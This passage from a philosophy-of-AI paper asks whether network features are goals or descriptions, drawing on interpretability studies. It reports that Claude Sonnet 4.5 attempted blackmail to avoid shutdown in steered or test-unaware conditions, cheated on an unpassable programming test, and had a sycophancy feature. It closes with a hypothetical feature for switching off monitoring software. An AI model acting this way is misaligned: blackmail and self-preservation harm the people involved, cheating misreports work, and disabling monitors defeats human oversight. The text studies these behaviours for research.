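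To test whether the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. This made the agent walk the long route and still solve the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random vectors of a similar size had the same effect in about 30% of cases. In levels where the agent had to push a box along the long route, the probe's vectors succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random vectors.

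So the same state predicts the agent's moves and causes them. This doesn't by itself support the two-reader case, because on Shea's definitions an instruction doesn't describe its own result just because it succeeds. The network itself would have to contain a circuit that relies on the prediction, whereas Bush and colleagues' probe reads the state from outside the network.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, and their results suggest where such a circuit might be. This network stores future moves in particular channels. The weights that connect these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

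Suppose the plan so far is to push a box right, from the third square of a row to the fourth. The next push in the plan has to start from the fourth square, where the box will be. The circuit that chooses moves uses the mark on the third square as an instruction to push the box right, while the circuit that extends the plan may use it as information about where the box will be. Both roles would concern whether the agent makes the push, because if it doesn't, the rest of the plan starts from a square the box never reaches.

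One objection to calling the second role descriptive is that, while the network is still comparing routes, the mark may represent only a move that the agent could make. A chess player can work out where a move would lead without expecting to make it, and this network also explores routes that it later drops. When a planned route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few steps, so another route can emerge. The case for a descriptive role is stronger once the network has settled on a route, because the later steps are then useful only if the agent makes the earlier ones.

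The training history is easier to interpret here than in a language model. The agent's moves changed the board during training, and the reward depended on the result, so training could well have kept both links because of the roles described above. But Bush and colleagues added their vectors to the network's stored state, which all its later computations can use. The agent then formed a different plan and took a different route, so the experiment doesn't separate the circuit that acts on the plan from the circuit that extends it.

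An earlier study came closer to finding something we might call a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and colleagues examined a network that had learned to move a mouse towards a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the mouse by editing those channels. If the channels both describe where the cheese is and direct the mouse to go there, they resemble the hen's call, and a single reader could account for both roles.

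### One representation with many readers

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how widely language models use certain representations. They were testing an analogy with *global workspace theory*, which holds that information becomes conscious in the brain when many processes can use it. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

The researchers first found a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, they calculated how changes in the activations affect the chance that the model will produce that token, either immediately or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. They call this the *Jacobian lens*. Although the method selects directions for their effect on the model's words, adding the direction for "lightning" to a user's message didn't make the model start talking about lightning. The model mentioned lightning only when it came to report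 whether it had detected an implanted thought.

Much of their evidence comes from swapping two of these directions. Suppose the activations contain "France" at strength 3 and "China" at strength 0.5, and the two directions are at right angles. After the swap, "France" has strength 0.5 and "China" has strength 3, while everything at right angles to both stays the same. The researchers made this swap in prompts about France's capital, main language, and continent. In each case, the model answered as if asked about China.

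They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The swap put the correct answer for the new word first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 trials when they doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original word had been only weakly represented.

These results are good evidence that different circuits can read one direction. They don't show that two circuits read it at the same time, because each prompt asked only one question. The model's weights provide some further evidence that circuits can share a direction. In the middle layers, the next processing layer amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions and connected them to unusually many neurons. But the uses in the country experiment all have the same direction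 of fit, because the model relies on the question being about France whether the answer is a capital or a language.

Some of their other experiments compare what a model reports with what it does. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the direction for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active in all these tasks. Across eight passages, it controlled the answers but had little effect on the language the model wrote in.

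A similar separation appeared with line length. When a question required the model to count the characters in a line, it answered "46". Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but it did not change where the model broke its lines when it continued the text. The model can therefore keep to a line length without using the number representation it uses to report that length.

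The results of both experiments resemble Zhao and colleagues' finding that language models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. The model uses different states to describe a language or line length and to act on it. A two-reader case would require a single state that the model uses for both.

A state can also affect both reports and conduct without having two directions of fit. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as the model read the prompt. With a set of these directions removed, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

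We could describe this without treating the representation as an instruction. The model represented the scenario as fictional and used that information both to discuss the scenario and to decide what to do. Both uses depend on the scenario being fictional.

### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and their colleagues at Anthropic found vectors that track emotions in a text and also change how the model behaves. To find them, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

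The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the vector for "terrified" followed the danger of the situation rather than the mood the user expressed. The user said they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still claimed to feel great.

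To test the effect on behavior, the researchers steered an earlier version of the model in a blackmail scenario. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the vector for "desperate" at 5% of the usual length of the activation vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero. The vector for "calm" had the opposite effect. On a programming task with a test the model couldn't honestly pass, adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating from 30% to 100%. In the example transcript, the model cheated without sounding desperate, so the vector can affect its behavior without visibly affecting its tone.

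Sofroniew and colleagues show that one vector can both track an emotion and change behaviour. But a character being desperate is a different condition from the model behaving as a desperate person would. They also steered with the vector throughout the blackmail scenario, so it could affect whatever interprets the situation as well as whatever chooses the response. The model may therefore have resorted to blackmail because it represented its situation as more hopeless.

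An experiment on preferences raises the same doubt. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers added an emotion vector only to the words describing some of them. The vector for "blissful" made the model choose those activities more often, and the vector for "hostile" made it choose them less often. This shows where in the text the vectors had their effect, but not which circuits used them. The "blissful" vector could make an activity seem more pleasant to the model or push the model towards choosing it.

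Conversations provide better evidence that one direction can have both descriptive and directive roles. The direction that tracked the user's emotion during the user's messages was very similar to the one that tracked the assistant's emotion during its replies. The direction for the other speaker's emotion was nearly at right angles to these. The model therefore seems to have one direction for the current speaker's emotion, whether the user or the model is writing.

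During the user's message, that direction can only describe, because the user has already written the text, but during the reply it can also affect what the model writes. Pretraining may explain this, since a model needs to represent the speaker's emotion to predict dialogue, and later training could adapt the same representation to producing replies. But here again, the direction has its two roles at different tokens.

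A vector might play both roles at the last token before the reply. The vectors' activity at this token correlated strongly with their activity during the reply (*r* = 0.87), while their activity at the end of the user's message correlated less strongly (*r* = 0.59). If the vector for "calm" is active at the last token before the reply, it might direct the model to write a calm reply. Another circuit could read the same vector as a description of the coming reply, for example to predict how the user will react. We would expect the same correlation if the vector only directed the reply, so it doesn't show that this second circuit exists.

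### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies meets all four conditions, and none changed a state for an acting circuit while leaving it unchanged for a circuit that relied on the outcome, or the reverse. The Sokoban networks seem the best place to try this, because they have two circuits that plausibly read the state, and the agent's own moves earned the reward during training.

Researchers could take two similar boards, one where the plan is to push a box right from a certain square and one where it is to push the box up from there. On the first board, they could patch the "up" mark into the circuit that chooses moves, while the weights that extend the plan still receive "right". The agent should then push the box up, but the next step of the plan should still start from the square on the right. If they instead patched "up" only into the weights that extend the plan, the agent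 should push the box right, but the next step should start from the square above.

The network that Bush and colleagues studied updates its state three times before each move and carries that state over to the next move, so a change made for one circuit could soon affect the other. Researchers would have to measure the immediate effects or hold the rest of the state at its original values.

If the patching worked, researchers could resume training on a version of the game in which most pushes send the box in an unpredictable direction. Planning from the square where the box was supposed to land would then be much less useful, but pushing the box towards its target would still be better than pushing it away. If training weakened the link that extends the plan but kept the link that chooses moves, this would be evidence that the plan-extending link had depended on the mark matching what happened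 to the box.

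## What it means to call a feature a goal

If one circuit uses a state to bring about an outcome and another uses the same state to predict it, calling that state one of the network's goals would be incomplete without saying which circuit it is a goal for. Calling Anscombe's shopping list an order is incomplete in the same way. The list is an order for the man who shops with it, but it is information for his daughter if she reads it beforehand to find out what there will be for dinner.

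We can complete the claim in at least five ways, and a version of the warehouse robot with more circuits helps to compare them. The steering circuit still reads the feature for bay 7 and drives the robot there, but five other circuits now read the feature too and rely on the robot's arrival. One reserves the dock, one turns on the lights, one opens the shutter, one warns other robots to keep clear, and one tells the staff where to collect the goods. Engineers trained all six circuits together with the feature. With respect to the robot's arrival, the feature has one directive reader and five descriptive ones.

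### Naming the reader

The simplest way to call a feature a goal is to name the circuit that uses it as one. The feature is a goal for the steering circuit and an expectation for the other five circuits. We can explain a driving error or a wasted reservation without deciding which use is more important, so it doesn't matter that more circuits use the feature as an expectation.

Calling the feature "a goal for the steering circuit" means only that the circuit has the job of getting the robot to the marked bay. A heart has a job too, and Butlin uses it as an example of something that has a function without being an agent. "Instruction" would be a safer word, because "goal" sounds as if the circuit wants something. People who ask about goals usually want to know what the whole robot is trying to do, and naming one of its circuits doesn't answer that question.

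### Going by the main use

We could label the feature by its dominant use. Among the circuits that read it, descriptive uses outnumber directive ones five to one, but that ratio depends on how we divide the network. The circuits for the lights and the shutter might share most of their components, so we could count them as one, and we could split the steering circuit into one for each wheel.

We could instead measure how strongly each circuit reads the feature. Suppose the overlap *w*·*v* is 0.9 for the steering circuit and 0.3 for each of the five others. The five smaller overlaps add up to 1.5, which is more than 0.9, so the feature counts as a description. If we square the overlaps before adding them, as statisticians often do with effects, the five add up to only 0.45, against 0.81 for the steering circuit, so the feature counts as an instruction.

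A better measure is how much each use adds to the reward, since direction of fit depends on why training kept each link. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, and the robot would reach the right bay in 10% of runs without the feature and 90% with it. The steering circuit's use of the feature is then worth 8 points a run. If each of the other five circuits gains 0.8 points, as the scheduler did, they gain 4 points together, and the feature again counts as an instruction. But if the engineers triple the stakes for those five circuits, they gain 12 points, and the feature counts as a description even though no weights have changed yet.

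This measure shows only how much each use matters, not what kind of use it is. Labeling a feature by its main use could also be dangerous. If a feature informs five harmless circuits and directs a sixth to sabotage code, labeling it a "description" could lead a safety team to miss the sabotage.

### The feature together with its reader

Perhaps the goal is the feature together with the steering circuit, not the feature alone. This fits well with *representationalism*, the view that having a belief or desire involves having an internal representation with the right content and role. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that probably most philosophers of mind accept some version of it for belief. In a familiar version, someone who wants rain has a representation of rain in her "desire box", and someone who believes it is raining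 has one in her "belief box". The boxes stand for roles, not places, so one representation could be in both.

This proposal also suggests that researchers looking for a goal should examine a network's weights as well as its activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a particular time, from *dispositional* ones, which a person has even when asleep. He expects a network's activations to encode the first kind and its weights to encode the second. The robot's goal of reaching bay 7 would depend on both, because the activation marks bay 7 on this run and the steering circuit's weights make the robot drive to the marked bay.

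It is harder to say which parts of the robot lie outside the goal. The steering circuit acts through wheel controllers, which act through motors, so if we include everything that helps the feature bring the robot to its destination, we include most of the robot. The feature is also part of five expectations, but one feature can be part of several things, just as two rooms can share a wall.

### Functions for parts and goals for wholes

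Butlin thinks that parts have functions but only whole systems have goals. He contrasts two neural networks, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. It received the correct label after each image, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari games, and its only feedback on its moves was the change in score. It had to learn that a move that earns nothing now can make points available later. Butlin concludes that DQN has goals and AlexNet does not, because training favored DQN's moves partly for their consequences.

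DQN used a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it calculates an error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *R* is the reward the system has just received, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts its estimate in the direction of the error.

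Suppose the robot learns in this way, with γ at 0.9. Every estimate starts at zero, and each adjustment covers half the error. At a junction, turning left earns 1 point and ends the run. Turning right earns nothing, but if the robot then drives on, it reaches bay 7 and earns 10 points. The first time it reaches the bay, the error for driving on is 10, so that estimate rises to 5. The next time it turns right, the error for the turn is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the turn rises to 2.25. The estimate for turning left never exceeds 1, so the robot now prefers to turn right, although the turn itself earns nothing.

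On Butlin's view, this robot has goals regardless of how many circuits read the feature. But a robot that behaved identically might have none. Butlin considers a system that learns to imitate a reinforcement learning agent from examples of what that agent would do in each situation. He denies that the imitator is an agent, because its own learning took no account of what its outputs led to. If the two systems ended up with identical weights, researchers would need the training records to tell which one had goals, even if they had studied every feature and all the circuits that read them.

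Butlin's account can show that the robot has goals, but not which one it is pursuing on this run. Deliveries to bay 7 and bay 8 earn the same reward, but the feature differs between them. Butlin says he isn't trying to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so he can allow that a feature represents the current goal of a system that counts as having goals for other reasons.

Interpretationists also start from the whole system. Lederman and Mahowald define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The robot goes round a fallen box, turns back after a wrong turn and stops when it gets to bay 7. On this view, the robot wants to get to bay 7 if the hypothesis that it wants to explains this behaviour well.

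Interpretationism has an advantage here. A robot with one shared feature and a robot with a separate copy for each circuit could behave identically on every ordinary run, and it would be odd if only one of them wanted to reach the bay. However, an interpretationist who knows what the robot wants still can't tell an engineer which feature to edit or what else the edit will affect.

### Content as a gloss

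On the view Egan defends in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the dispute about the feature's content is partly about what we want to explain. She thinks vehicles are real, but theorists assign contents to them partly for practical reasons. Her simplest example is an adding machine in which two states cause a third. We interpret the first two as 2 and 3 and the third as 5, but the first two would cause the third in the same way if nobody interpreted them.

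Egan calls such an interpretation a *gloss* on the theory of how a system works. The theory describes what the system computes, how it does so, and what its states normally correlate with. The gloss connects this to the ability we wanted to explain, such as seeing or grasping. Philosophers have long argued about whether the state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the answer depends on what we are explaining. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, while "small dark moving thing" may better suit an explanation of its visual system.

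For the robot, the theory describes the feature, the six weighted sums and what each circuit does with its own sum. An engineer investigating late deliveries can paraphrase the feature as *go to bay 7*, and a colleague investigating wasted reservations can paraphrase it as *the robot will be at bay 7*, without the two disagreeing.

These choices aren't arbitrary. Egan says we could interpret a system's states as share prices only if they tracked the market, and that we have to explain how the system uses them to do what it does. Nobody could justify glossing the robot's feature as *the battery is low*. An engineer asking about deliveries has to look at the steering circuit, and one asking about reservations has to look at the scheduler. So I think Egan's view leads back to naming the reader, at least for this robot.

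Shea uses content to explain why a system succeeds, whereas Egan holds that content doesn't causally explain anything. For her, "the robot went to bay 7 because that was its goal" would be a convenient summary of an account of activations and weights. On either view, though, further training on the waxed floor should affect the scheduler's link and the steering circuit's link differently.

Saying which circuit reads the feature seems the best way to describe it, because this lets us predict what will happen when something goes wrong. Whether the robot has a goal depends on the robot as a whole, not only on whether one of its circuits uses the feature to direct behavior.

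### What a desire needs beyond an instruction

A desire normally works together with beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring that *p* as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about *p* if one's beliefs were true. Suppose the robot has an internal map that wrongly puts bay 7 in aisle 2. If the robot wants to reach bay 7, it should drive to aisle 2. Going to the wrong aisle is therefore evidence of a desire, because a feature that only sets off a fixed series of turns would take the robot to the right place regardless of the map.

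Researchers could run the test by editing the map without changing the feature. They could also block the usual route to see whether the robot finds another, which is close to what Ward requires of any directive representation. Similarly, an expectation whose only possible effect is to open a shutter is a poor candidate for a belief, because a belief should be usable for whatever goal the robot has at the time.

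In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder rejects what he calls the "standard theory", the view that desires are states that move us to act. He thinks that desires typically cause motivation and pleasure, but that reward is what makes a state a desire. On his theory, a woman wants her sister to phone if representing that her sister has phoned contributes to a reward signal in her brain, which drives a certain kind of learning.

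The robot's feature doesn't obviously meet this condition. If the engineers calculated the reward from a sensor in the bay, the feature guided the steering circuit but did nothing to make arriving there rewarding. The feature would come closer to a desire if the robot calculated its own reward by checking whether it had reached the bay that the feature marks. Schroeder's theory also seems to imply that the robot has no desires once engineers freeze its weights, because a reward signal could then no longer cause learning. On Butlin's account, the frozen robot would still have its goals.

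Other theories add requirements. Some philosophers think that desires direct attention, so a robot that wants to reach bay 7 should notice a sign for the bay sooner than an equally visible sign for the canteen. On the hedonic theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a robot without experiences couldn't want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could conceivably act from duty without any pleasure, and that most theories don't tie desire to consciousness.

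### Goals in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most of these theories, some AI systems already have desires. Their example is the *language agent*, which combines a language model with a program that stores its observations, plans and goals as text. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

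The agent seems to have a desire on Stalnaker's definition, because it acted in ways that would make the party a success if its information about the town were correct. An interpretationist can also attribute the desire to it, since it is hard to explain so many conversations without mentioning the party. A representationalist can point to the sentence that states the goal and to the program that passes that sentence to the language model for planning.

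In Smallville, the sentence saying that an agent wants to throw a party is a goal because the program uses it to choose what she does. If the program used it only to write biographies of the residents, the sentence would describe the agent but wouldn't lead to a party. The program also stores agents' plans in the same memory as their observations. A plan to decorate the café on Friday can therefore guide what the agent does that day, and she can also consult it on Thursday to tell a friend where she will be. Researchers can find both uses by reading the program, but in a neural network they have to run experiments to find which components use a feature.

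If a language agent wants a party, that desire belongs to the agent, not to the language model inside it, which could also serve a neighbouring agent with quite different goals. This distinction also matters when we call a feature a goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act to assess whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. Finding a directive feature in a model would be evidence about its representations, but would leave much about its dispositions open.

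### Labelling and steering

Researchers who labelled the robot's feature by what activates it would probably call it "order for bay 7". That label would be accurate whether or not a circuit used the feature to steer the robot to the bay, so they couldn't tell from the label that one does.

Researchers labelled a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, "sycophancy" because it was active when the model flattered its user. The label doesn't settle what the feature represents. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature might represent that the conversation contains flattery, or represent flattering the user as something to do. It might also be a by-product of flattery that represents nothing. To choose between these, researchers would need to know which circuits read the feature and what they do with it.

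Successful steering can mislead in the opposite way. Another feature in the same model was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and amplifying the feature made the model talk about the bridge constantly. This shows that the feature can change what the model writes, but not that it is only an instruction to write about the bridge. Other circuits may use the same feature to answer a question about San Francisco. An engineer who steered with the robot's feature and watched only the wheels would find the directive reader and miss the other five readers.

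### Removing a goal

Suppose the engineers no longer want the robot to follow orders for bay 7. They could ablate the feature, which would remove it from all six circuits. Or they could change only the steering circuit's weights, replacing *w* with *w* − (*w*·*v*)*v*. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *w* is (1, 0.5), then *w*·*v* is 1, and the new weights are (0.4, −0.3). Their dot product with *v* is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so the steering circuit can no longer read the feature directly, but the other five still can.

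The second edit looks more careful, since it removes the goal and keeps the knowledge. But the other circuits' knowledge was about where the robot would go, and the robot no longer goes there. Suppose there are ten bays and a robot without directions ends up at bay 7 in one run out of ten. Suppose also that the five circuits do nothing if the feature is missing. For orders to bay 7, the results are:

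| Edit | Runs in which the robot reaches bay 7 | Mean gain for each of the other five circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.8 |
| Remove the feature for all six circuits | 10% | 0 |
| Cut only the link to the steering circuit | 10% | −0.8 |

The selective edit is worse for the five circuits than deleting the feature, because they still prepare for the robot to come when it seldom does. If an instruction and a description are about the same condition, removing the instruction can make the description false. The engineers would also have to retrain the five circuits or cut their links.

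When the conditions differ, the selective edit is better. Suppose a language model has a feature for misleading text. Several circuits use it to spot scam emails and doubtful sources, and one uses it to make the model's own replies misleading. Deleting the feature might stop the model from misleading people, but it would also make the model easier to fool. Cutting only the feature's link to the circuit that shapes replies would leave the model able to recognise scams, because whether an email is misleading doesn't depend on what the model does.

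Editing a single use may be difficult in practice. Chalmers discusses a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". The edit affected some uses of the fact but not others, and an attempt to remove a goal could fail in the same way.

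A feature can also gain or lose a directive use without itself changing. Suppose developers freeze a model's early layers and fine-tune the later ones. If an early feature had only helped the model recognise misleading text, the later layers could learn to use it to mislead. The feature's direction, activating texts and probe accuracy would stay the same. An audit from before the fine-tuning would be out of date, even if the layer it examined was frozen.

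### Reading attitudes from a network

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to identify a network's attitudes towards propositions, such as belief and desire, as well as its concepts. He calls this project *propositional interpretability*. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the network might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Researchers who knew the proposition would still need to identify the attitude, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has starting a war as its goal.

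Chalmers's central challenge is to build a *thought logger*, which would take the facts about a network's computation and list the network's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might begin with the goal of winning, then record a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. He expects this to take decades.

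Existing methods each supply only part of what a logger would need. Chalmers divides theories of content into those based on *information* (what a state correlates with) and those based on *use* (what the state causes). A probe relies on information. Researchers must know whether each proposition is true to train one, which works for the position of a piece on a board but doesn't help find goals, because a goal can concern something false. Meng and colleagues' method for locating facts relies on use, but it tests one prepared proposition at a time. Sparse autoencoders can find features nobody was looking for, but these are mostly concepts. A model's written reasoning may include its goals in plain words, but it is often an inaccurate account of what produced the answer.

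If direction of fit depends on the reader, a thought logger would also have to apply the use principle to each reader separately. The log entry "Goal: the robot is at bay 7" would be true but incomplete. A fuller log would record an instruction for the steering circuit and an expectation for each of the other five. These expectations could also vary in strength, since a circuit whose mistakes do more harm needs a more reliable feature.

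This could make the log very large. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at once. If each active feature had 50 substantial readers, a complete log would need 5,000 entries per token. Researchers would have to group readers by what they do, or trace only the features that matter for safety.

A shorter log could record just that the robot *intends* to be at bay 7. Someone who intends to do something usually also expects to do it, so this one entry could cover all six circuits. But the entry would become inaccurate if an engineer cut the steering link and left the expectations in place. A logger that recorded which circuits read the feature could register the change.

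Chalmers also suggests that some features may stand for attitudes, which the network binds to propositions. A general "goal" feature might combine with "bay 7" in one run and "bay 8" in the next. A logger could then read the attitude directly from the activations. But somebody would first have to show that the feature meant "goal" and not, say, "topic of the last order". The evidence would be that circuits act to bring about whatever the feature is bound to. The logger would therefore still depend on facts about the circuits that read the feature, although it wouldn't have to trace them again at every token.

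His proposal can accommodate this. He expects researchers to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories as they learn more, and "descriptive about the arrival for the scheduler" could be one of them. He also suggests *mechanism logging*, which would record the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude. If direction of fit is relative to readers, that record has to include the mechanisms that use a state as well as those that produce it.

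### Are goals too cheap?

If a feature is a goal for any circuit that uses it as an instruction, then it counts as a goal only when such a circuit exists. A little fine-tuning could give any feature such a circuit, but that possibility doesn't make every feature a goal now. Similarly, a rain forecast would become an instruction if a pilot took it as an order to seed the clouds, but that possibility doesn't make weather forecasts orders.

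The objection is harder to dismiss when the circuits that read the feature already exist. In a language model, a feature for coffee may well make words about coffee more likely, and the same is probably true of thousands of other topics. If that were enough to make a feature a goal, a model that read about coffee would have the goal of writing about it. But the requirement about training history excludes models trained only to predict text, and Ward's account excludes features that only trigger certain words.

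Many features might still count as instructions. This is not a serious problem, because not every instruction is a desire. A desire also has to do things like combine with beliefs or contribute to learning. Even so, some philosophers are willing to accept goals or attitudes in very simple systems. Chalmers allows that a thermostat has a goal in an extended sense, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism is compatible with very simple creatures having attitudes.

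Anyone who finds this too generous can adopt a stricter standard for whether the system has goals and still describe each feature relative to the mechanism that reads it. On Butlin's account, a thermostat has no goals because it doesn't learn. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally has none either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. But both could contain a state that some mechanism uses as an instruction.

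It would also be useful to measure how easily training can make a circuit use a descriptive feature as an instruction. Suppose a model has a feature that detects attempts to switch off monitoring software, and a few hundred training examples are enough to make another circuit use that feature as an instruction to switch the software off. The model doesn't have this goal before the training, but its developers should know how few examples would give it one.
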